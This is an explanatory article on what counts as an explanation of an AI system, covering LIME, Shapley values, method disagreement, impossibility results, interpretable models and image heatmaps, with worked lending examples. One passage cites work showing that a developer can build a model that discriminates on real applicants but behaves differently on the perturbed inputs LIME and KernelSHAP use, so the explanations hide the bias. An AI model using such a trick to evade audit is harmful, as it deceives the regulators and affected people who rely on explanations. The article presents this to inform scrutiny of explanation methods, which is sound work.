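# What counts as an explanation of an AI system: feature attribution, concepts, mechanisms and the needs of policymakers

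## What people mean by an explanation of an AI system

An explanation of an AI system is an account, for some audience, of why the system produced a particular output or how it produces outputs of a certain kind. Interpretability is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people; lawyers and policymakers more often say explainability and mean much the same. The field is needed because of how people now build AI. In machine learning, developers supply examples and a training procedure, and the procedure determines the details of how the finished system turns inputs into outputs. Nobody writes those details down as rules, so when a bank's system turns down a loan or a hospital's system marks a scan as diseased, there is no rulebook to consult. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing for policymakers, describes some of these systems as too complicated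 for even expert users to understand fully.

What counts as an explanation of an AI system is not fully settled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, often as though it had a mathematical definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

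### Inside a trained model

A trained model is a long calculation with fixed settings. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them, and outputs one or more numbers. Each item of input data, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is an input feature. The settings, called weights, are multipliers that the training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples well enough. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the calculation runs in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Researchers call these intermediate results activations.

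A made-up lending model has all of these parts. Its input features are an applicant's yearly income and debts, both in tens of thousands of pounds. It has one layer of two units between input and output. Unit A computes max(0, income − debts), which is income minus debts, or zero if that is negative. Unit B computes max(0, 2 × debts − income). The output is a score, A − 2 × B, and the bank lends if the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 gets A = 1, B = 1 and a score of −1, so the bank refuses.

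Anyone can check that by hand. A seems to represent money left over after debts, and B a penalty that starts once debts exceed half of income. These are a reader's interpretations, since the model's file contains only the multipliers. They are easy to find and check with two units, but a large language model has billions of weights. Someone with the full list could in principle repeat every multiplication and still not know which ones made the model give one answer rather than another.

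Even a small model can be misread, as Lipton shows with a linear model, the simplest kind, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu. Lipton also retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model of deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, and fewer of them died. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would take away the care that had produced these patients' low scores.

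### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Lipton sorted the meanings of interpretability he found into two groups. Some people want transparency, which means knowing how the model works. Others will accept a post hoc explanation, which someone produces after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Such an explanation may be useful without revealing much about how the model works.

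Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lending model easily meets this standard. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, a branch in a decision tree (a model that works as a series of yes-or-no questions) might read "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

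A model can have one of these properties and lack another, which is why Lipton rejected the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model with a huge number of inputs is not practically simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through. To compete on accuracy, linear models also often need input features that have been so heavily reworked that they no longer make intuitive sense, while neural networks tend to take raw data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still sorts its models by Lipton's kinds of transparency, but it has to limit the depth of its decision trees before it can count them as simulatable.

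Human beings have none of these properties. People explain their decisions post hoc, and Lipton remarks that, for all anyone knows, they decide by one process and explain by another. A post hoc explanation of a model can be a written reason, a picture of what part of a network responds to, or a set of similar cases ("this tumour looks to the model like these others"). Such explanations let developers keep a model that is accurate but unreadable. However, developers may tune the explanations until people like them, and so end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. Lipton compares this to college admissions and hiring, where references to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination by race or gender.

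### When a system needs explaining, and how to test the explanation

Many systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. They argue that the need for explanation comes from "incompleteness", which means that people want something from the system that they cannot fully write down as a training goal or a test. A lender may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness to give it. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A clinical system may aim to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

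Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, even when it is large, but they cannot quantify a consideration that nobody thought to include. An explanation gives people a chance to notice the omission. Lipton similarly traces the demand for interpretability to the mismatch between the score that training optimises and the consequences that people face in real use.

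If that is right, demand for explanations should vary by use, and the Royal Society reports some evidence that it does. In 2018, citizens' juries in Britain considered AI for diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching kidney donors with recipients and choosing offenders for rehabilitation programmes. The jurors gave explanations high priority in some of these settings but cared more about accuracy in others. Explanations mattered more to them where someone might need one to challenge the decision or to behave differently next time.

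Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability over five years, and thought most of the field relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it" to tell good explanations from bad ones. They proposed three levels of evaluation.

The most demanding level, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real people doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the experimenters check whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can do it. Volunteers may be given an input and an explanation and asked to predict the model's output, or to say what change to the input would change the output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher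 picks a measurable proxy, such as the number of features in a model, and tries to improve it. This is by far the cheapest option, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

The field has still not settled what counts as an explanation. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

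### What people want when they ask why

Both of these early papers came from computer scientists thinking about models, whereas Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, started from the people who receive explanations. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Philosophers have rival theories of what an explanation is, but Miller focused on the everyday kind, where one person tells another why a particular thing happened. He complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

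The finding Miller stresses most is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

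Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small creatures into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it labels a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", a complete answer is that the creature has six legs and spiders have eight. The answer can leave out eyes, wings and stingers. If the question is why "beetle" rather than "fly", the answer has to cite the number of eyes instead, because flies also have six legs. A contrastive question is therefore often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. However, people tend to leave the alternative, called the foil, unstated, so a system that explains its own outputs must identify it. Treating "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't solve this problem, because a proper answer would again have to list every cause.

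Miller reports Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber's view that some why-questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of plain curiosity and want the whole causal story. They also distinguish several sorts of contrast. The refused borrower, for example, may want to know why the bank refused her when she expected it to accept, why it refused her and accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. Each question has a different answer, even though the model and the score are the same.

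People also explain selectively, picking one or two causes from a possibly endless list, with predictable biases. They prefer causes to statistics, so "most applicants like you default" leaves them unsatisfied unless something explains why such applicants default. Explanations are also social, part of an exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. Miller therefore concludes that extracting the chain of causes inside an AI model and showing it to a person is only what he calls causal attribution. An expert may be able to build an explanation from that chain, but most lay users could not, even if it were presented well.

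### Convincing explanations and correct ones

Miller also raises the worrying possibility that, if an explanation is meant to win a user's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces her might work better than the true one.

Researchers distinguish between the plausibility and the faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is right about the model. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP stands for natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its output. In fact, it highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation,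 so they trust the correct outputs more and do better at their task, even though all the highlights misreport what the model relied on.

The example is extreme, but it shows a limit of the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests. Testing an explanation with real users on a real task can show that it helps them, but not that it is faithful to the model. Asking people whether the explanation seems right does not solve this, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes.

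How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They are equally suspicious of models that developers advertise as readable by design. Many researchers treated attention, a component that weights the parts of a text, as a ready-made explanation until later work cast doubt on it. They think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some input. They would rather researchers report how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs than keep producing counterexamples.

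Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent reasons for their own answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that developers train these models in ways that favour plausible self-explanations over faithful ones, and they warn of doctors who accept such explanations unchecked. However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured the faithfulness of models' written explanations by intervening on their activations, and found that more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes beyond a warning about evidence and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

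(One trap for readers of this literature: some authors use "faithfulness" for something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in work on invented facts the word can mean that an output sticks to what the user supplied. An answer could do that perfectly while the model's stated reasons for it were false.)

### One output or the whole model

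Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour in general.

In the made-up lending model, the refused applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 2, and a small rise in her debts lowers her score by five times the rise. A second applicant has the same income but debts of only 1. Unit B gives zero for her, her score is 2, and a small rise in her debts lowers her score only by the amount of the rise. "Debts weigh very heavily" is therefore a good local explanation of the refusal, but it doesn't describe the second applicant's case well. The global explanation is that debts lower the score much more steeply once they pass half of income, which nobody could infer from either case alone. The Royal Society suggests that local explanations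 usually serve users best, while developers may need global ones to learn where a system will do well or badly.

Methods for explaining AI systems fall into four families. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its share in one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this as one narrow problem within explanation. Concept-based explanation looks for familiar human concepts, such as stripes, in a model's activations and measures how sensitive the output is to them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to establish the causal steps that a network's internal parts carry out, though researchers use "mechanistic" in more than one sense. Self-description uses the system's own words, such as the reasons a language model writes for its answer. Mechanistic interpretability does not fit neatly into Lipton's division, which he said was not absolute,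 because researchers do the work after training, as with post hoc explanation, but aim for transparency.

### Who is asking

A single lending model may have to satisfy several people who want quite different things from it.

| Who asks | A typical question about the lending model | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I dispute or change? | The few factors that decided her case, in plain words |
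| The developer | Where does the score go wrong, and what in the data or the network causes the errors? | Technical detail about the model and about the training examples behind its mistakes |
| The loan officer, as domain expert | Does the score rest on things that bear on repayment? | An account in terms of income, debts and the other features of the trade |
| The regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully across all its decisions? | A summary of the whole system, with assurance about how the bank handles data |

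The needs in the table are based on the Royal Society and Orgad and colleagues, who each list audiences and what they require. Orgad and colleagues include end users, who can trust an output or override it, but have no separate entry for people affected by someone else's system, such as a refused applicant, who cannot override the decision. The Royal Society includes people subject to a decision, who may want to know which factors led to it.

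The explanation a person needs also depends on their time and training. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a clinician at a bedside has to take in an explanation quickly, while someone checking a system for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. A specialist may even prefer a larger, more sophisticated model if it confirms what she knows. A hospital ethicist may care only whether the same model leads to ethical decisions.

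An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs an explanation she can dispute. Lipton, writing when a European right to explanation was still in prospect, asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". He thought a useful explanation would have to make clear, falsifiable claims, and that there would have to be some way to change the decision if those claims were false. We should therefore ask of any explanation of an AI system what it explains, to whom, and what would show it to be wrong. If the bank tells the applicant that she was refused because of her debts, it is making a claim to her about one output. Anyone with access to the model can test that claim by changing her debts from 2 to 1 and checking whether the score rises above zero, which it does, to 2. If the bank tells her instead that the model took her overall profile into account, no rerun of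 the model could show that to be false.

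## A refused loan: scoring the inputs, or using a model that can be read

Feature attribution, or scoring the inputs, is a common way to explain models that use tabular data (records with named columns such as income or age). Some critics think it is the wrong approach for serious decisions, and that a lender should instead use a model simple enough to read.

A second made-up lending model helps to compare the two approaches. It takes two input features, an applicant's yearly income in thousands of pounds and her number of missed payments, and outputs a score out of 100. One applicant with an income of 20 and 4 missed payments scores 20, and the bank refuses her. The model is a black box to the bank's staff, who can run it on any input but cannot follow how it arrives at a score.

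### Fitting a simple model near one case

A complicated model may behave quite simply near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, by removing random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with few features, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights of the simple model are the explanation.

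Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ records which words or patches that copy kept. The closeness weight π(z) shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of words or patches in an explanation.

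"Why Should I Trust You?" describes applying LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy score did not reveal.

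LIME can fail if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, because no linear model will then fit. It can also fail if the simple model's features can't represent what the black box relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain. The user also has to decide how close to the input counts as nearby. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that users should not overlook.

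### Dividing up the score

Another approach compares the applicant with a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference between their scores among the features. Suppose the baseline is the bank's average applicant, with an income of 30, 1 missed payment and a score of 60. The refused applicant's score is 40 points lower. One way to divide the 40 points is to change the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's, one feature at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step.

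If income changes first, the score goes from 60 to 50, and then to 20 when the missed payments change. If the missed payments change first, it goes from 60 to 30 and then to 20. Income accounts for −10 in both orders and missed payments for −30, so these are their shares.

When the two orders disagree, the method takes the average. The result is called a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

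φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is added to S. With two features, each order has a weight of one half.

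The shares always add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. Here the shares are −10 and −30, which add up to −40, the difference between the applicant's 20 and the baseline's 60. Shapley proved that only one rule has this property and three others: features that always make the same difference get equal shares, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought Shapley values into wide use for AI models in 2017 under the name SHAP.

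Computing exact Shapley values takes about 2ᵈ runs of a model with d features, which means four runs for this lender's model but over a million for a model with twenty features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore estimates them from a sample of possible alterations to the input. Sarpong and Commey explain that it fits a linear model to the altered inputs, much as LIME does, but weights them so that fitting all possible alterations would give the exact Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, a faster method can compute the exact values.

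### How the baseline changes the reason

The bank could just as well compare the refused applicant with its average approved applicant, who has an income of 50, no missed payments and a score of 90. The model gives 55 to someone with an income of 20 and no missed payments, and 60 to someone with an income of 50 and 4 missed payments. If income changes first, it accounts for −35 (from 90 to 55). If it changes second, it accounts for −40 (from 60 to 20). The average for income is −37.5, and the same calculation gives −32.5 for missed payments.

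| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (30, 1) | 60 | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| Average approved applicant (50, 0) | 90 | −37.5 | −32.5 | −70 |

Both rows have the same model, applicant and score, but the main reason for the low score depends on whom she is compared with. It is missed payments, by a factor of three, when she is compared with the average applicant, and income when she is compared with the average approved applicant.

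A baseline serves the same purpose as Miller's foil, the alternative that the person asking has in mind. "Why did I score lower than most people who apply?" and "Why did I score lower than the people you lend to?" are different questions with different answers. If the bank tells the applicant only "main reason: income", she can't tell which question it has answered.

Someone also has to choose what it means for a feature to be absent, and this choice is less visible. The second row of the table uses the score of someone who earns 50 and has missed 4 payments, and there may be hardly any such people. Some versions of SHAP avoid unlikely combinations by averaging over realistic cases that share the known features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give different values whenever features are correlated. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can exploit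 the unlikely combinations by training a model to discriminate when it scores real people but not when it scores the odd inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so that the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

### Six methods, one prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often attribution methods conflict in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all said the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so by disagreement they meant different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs.

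The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. One covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and another covered 1,000 German credit applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on the credit data, possibly because its twenty features can be ordered in more ways than the seven in the COMPAS data. On a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

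Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which makes it plausible but is no evidence that it is faithful to the model. When participants were asked how they settle such disagreements in their day-to-day work, 86% of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no method, though only 14 people answered. Two of them used a measure of faithfulness.

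*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective, without claiming that the explanations are accurate. Two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so a lender who trained its model this way would see fewer conflicting explanations but have no better evidence about why the model refused anyone.

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution by arguing that much of this disagreement isn't real. Methods that use different baselines, or treat absent features differently, compute different quantities, so we should expect their results to differ. They consider dependence on the baseline correct behaviour unless the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. Before reporting that two methods disagree, a researcher should check that both explain the same output in terms of the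 same features, compare their baselines and their treatment of absent features, and rule out sampling error.

The proposed checklist for anyone who publishes attributions has ten items. Three define the question: the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the display processes the numbers, and the baseline. Four describe the method, including how it represents an absent feature, which orders or samples it uses, which mathematical properties it has and how large its sampling error could be. The last three cover the evidence to report: a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that might apply.

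A bank that followed the checklist would have to tell the applicant that the −37.5 for income is relative to the average approved applicant, and anyone with access to the model could then check the figure. But disclosing the baseline doesn't settle which one the bank should use. A bank that preferred to emphasize missed payments over income could choose the other baseline and disclose that instead.

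### What attributions cannot tell the applicant

The applicant may instead want to know whether her score would go up if she earned a little more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the negative share for income cannot be relied on to answer this, even when everyone agrees on the baseline.

In the made-up lender example, with the average applicant as the baseline, the Shapley values use the model's score at only four combinations of income and missed payments: (30, 1), (20, 1), (30, 4) and (20, 4). Suppose that an income of 22 with 4 missed payments scores 25 in one model and 15 in another. If the two models give the same scores at those four inputs, their Shapley values are identical, −10 for income and −30 for missed payments. Yet raising the applicant's income from 20 to 22 would raise her score in the first model and lower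 it in the second.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method common for images. The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough for any local behaviour the user has in mind to continue in straight-line pieces beyond that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size, built from units like the max(0, …) units of the first lending model, meet this second assumption.

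The user then has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "a higher income raises the score here" and "a higher income lowers it here", from the attribution alone. Call the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true the specificity, and the chance of rejecting it when the second is true the sensitivity. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

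specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and so does exactly as well as the theorem allows.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, so a refused applicant cannot use it to work out what to change. An attribution of zero also does not imply that the model ignores the feature, so it is not evidence that a medical model does not rely on, say, a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measure of patient survival. Without further assumptions, that inference is not guaranteed to be more reliable than a guess.

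A worst-case theorem may not describe the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks to similar accuracy and sampled 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether attributions could have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output at the input itself) sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was near chance on images.

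Attribution can still answer some questions about how the output would change. If the model is linear, all the methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change to a feature. Shapley values also correctly divide the gap between one score and another among the features.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many nearby inputs. If there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change, they can calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would give no false alarms and catch over 90% of the cases where the output can move that much. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features, and by the same formula a single feature would need only five. The refused applicant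 is asking about a single feature, so her question is easy to answer if someone with access to the model is willing to run it for her.

Even that only answers a question about the model. In her life, a higher income might also lead to fewer missed payments. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, blames the field's disputes on its neglect of causes, and argues that a true causal model of the system is necessary and sufficient for explaining it. But he defines a complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so his conclusion follows in large part from his definition. Nobody has such a model of borrowers, as he more or less concedes when he calls it an elusive target.

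### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wants developers to replace black boxes and their explanations in high-stakes decisions with models restricted to a form that people can follow. For tabular data, this often means a model with very few parts, such as a short list of rules.

The made-up lender might use this list of rules: refuse anyone with more than three missed payments; otherwise, refuse anyone with an income under 25 and more than one missed payment; otherwise, lend. The refused applicant has 4 missed payments, so the first rule is the whole reason for her refusal, and nobody has to choose a baseline to find it. She can also see that a higher income would not have helped.

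Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations is that they must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. The objection is weaker when the explanation covers only one case, because the bank can check that explanation by rerunning the model.

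But matching the outputs isn't enough either, because an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs from features that the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. (This would not make it fair.) Since COMPAS is proprietary, outsiders cannot inspect it to find out.

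She also has practical complaints about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their record (nearly three quarters, if the errors are independent). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but she suspects many don't know that COMPAS leaves it out. With a readable model, they could see the omission.

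As a replacement for COMPAS, she offers a list of three if-then rules based on a person's age and number of past crimes. A machine-learning algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching data for if-then patterns. She reports that the list predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In her view, such lists have not displaced COMPAS partly because nobody can charge for each use of rules so short.

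Her team also took this approach to credit. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans secured on their homes, and then explain it. The team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

She has a general reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit a limited, noisy set of records about equally well. If the group of good models is large and varied, people can probably read at least one of them. This argument makes a readable model likely, but it does not guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

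Attribution also runs into trouble when many models are equally good. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together among a bank's customers. One accurate model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on savings, and the bank may switch between them just by retraining. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model will then change even though the customers have not, while a ranking that stays the same will misdescribe one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A readable model does not avoid the problem entirely. Its rules accurately describe how this bank decides, but another bank's equally accurate model could refuse the same applicant for a different reason.

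### Accuracy, images and text

For tabular data with meaningful features, Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate and so lead to worse decisions, which is the usual objection to her position. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did.

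Krishna and colleagues provide some independent evidence for her claim, though they were not testing it. On the COMPAS data, where the task was to predict the tool's own risk category, logistic regression (a simple, roughly linear method) and a neural network both reached 84% accuracy. On the German credit data, logistic regression reached 74% and the neural network 70%. The credit test had only 200 applicants, so that gap is about eight people. This is weak evidence that the simpler model is better, but the results do suggest that the neural network had no large advantage.

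Readability also has limits as a safeguard. Lipton noted that even a linear model becomes unreadable with enough features. Ribeiro and colleagues agree, and they want an explanation method to work on any model so that a developer can compare candidates before choosing one. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

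The argument has nevertheless spread beyond computer science. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) want policymakers to distinguish between models built to be readable and models explained afterwards, especially where the risks are high. All three work for a company that develops explainable models, so they have a commercial interest in the distinction.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and text. A single pixel, unlike income or a missed payment, means nothing on its own, so a doctor could easily read a short rule about the brightness of three pixels but would learn nothing about the scan from it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much more difficult to define there. She thinks developers can still build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having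 a model compare new cases with familiar ones. Her strongest evidence, though, comes from criminal records, credit files and electrical cables. Some researchers now train language models to be more readable, but the most widely used models aren't trained this way, so anyone who wants to know why one produced an output has to explain it after the fact.

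## Image heatmaps and the randomisation test

Even a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives an image classifier 10,000 input features, so researchers usually display the features' scores as a picture rather than a list. In this picture, called a heatmap or saliency map, the brightest pixels have the highest scores. A doctor can lay one over a scan and see at once whether the brightest pixels fall on the suspected tumour or on a corner of the film. This makes heatmaps easy to read and very persuasive, but some popular kinds look much the same when the network has learned nothing.

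### How a heatmap is made

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "junco" (a small bird) or "espresso". The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of one class's score with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. This gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Software can compute it for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network from the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these maps to help a program separate objects from their backgrounds, without training a network specifically for that task.

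The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, and the output 1 − max(0, 1 − x). If x is the brightness of a pixel, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would drop to 0 if the pixel were black.

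Another common method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In a linear model, the gradient is the pixel's weight, so the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the one-pixel example, the product is 0 × 2, which is still zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. The method starts from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and brightens it gradually into the real image x, collecting gradients on the way:

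IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In practice, a program averages the gradients at between 20 and 300 points. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

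Integrated gradients are always complete in this way, as Shapley values are, though the two methods may divide the total differently. By the chain rule, the score at any point on the path from x′ to x changes with α at a rate of Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ, summed over the pixels. Integrating this rate along the path gives the total change, so Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′). The choice of baseline matters here too. For example, with a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image gets an attribution of zero, even if the network is responding to how dark it is.

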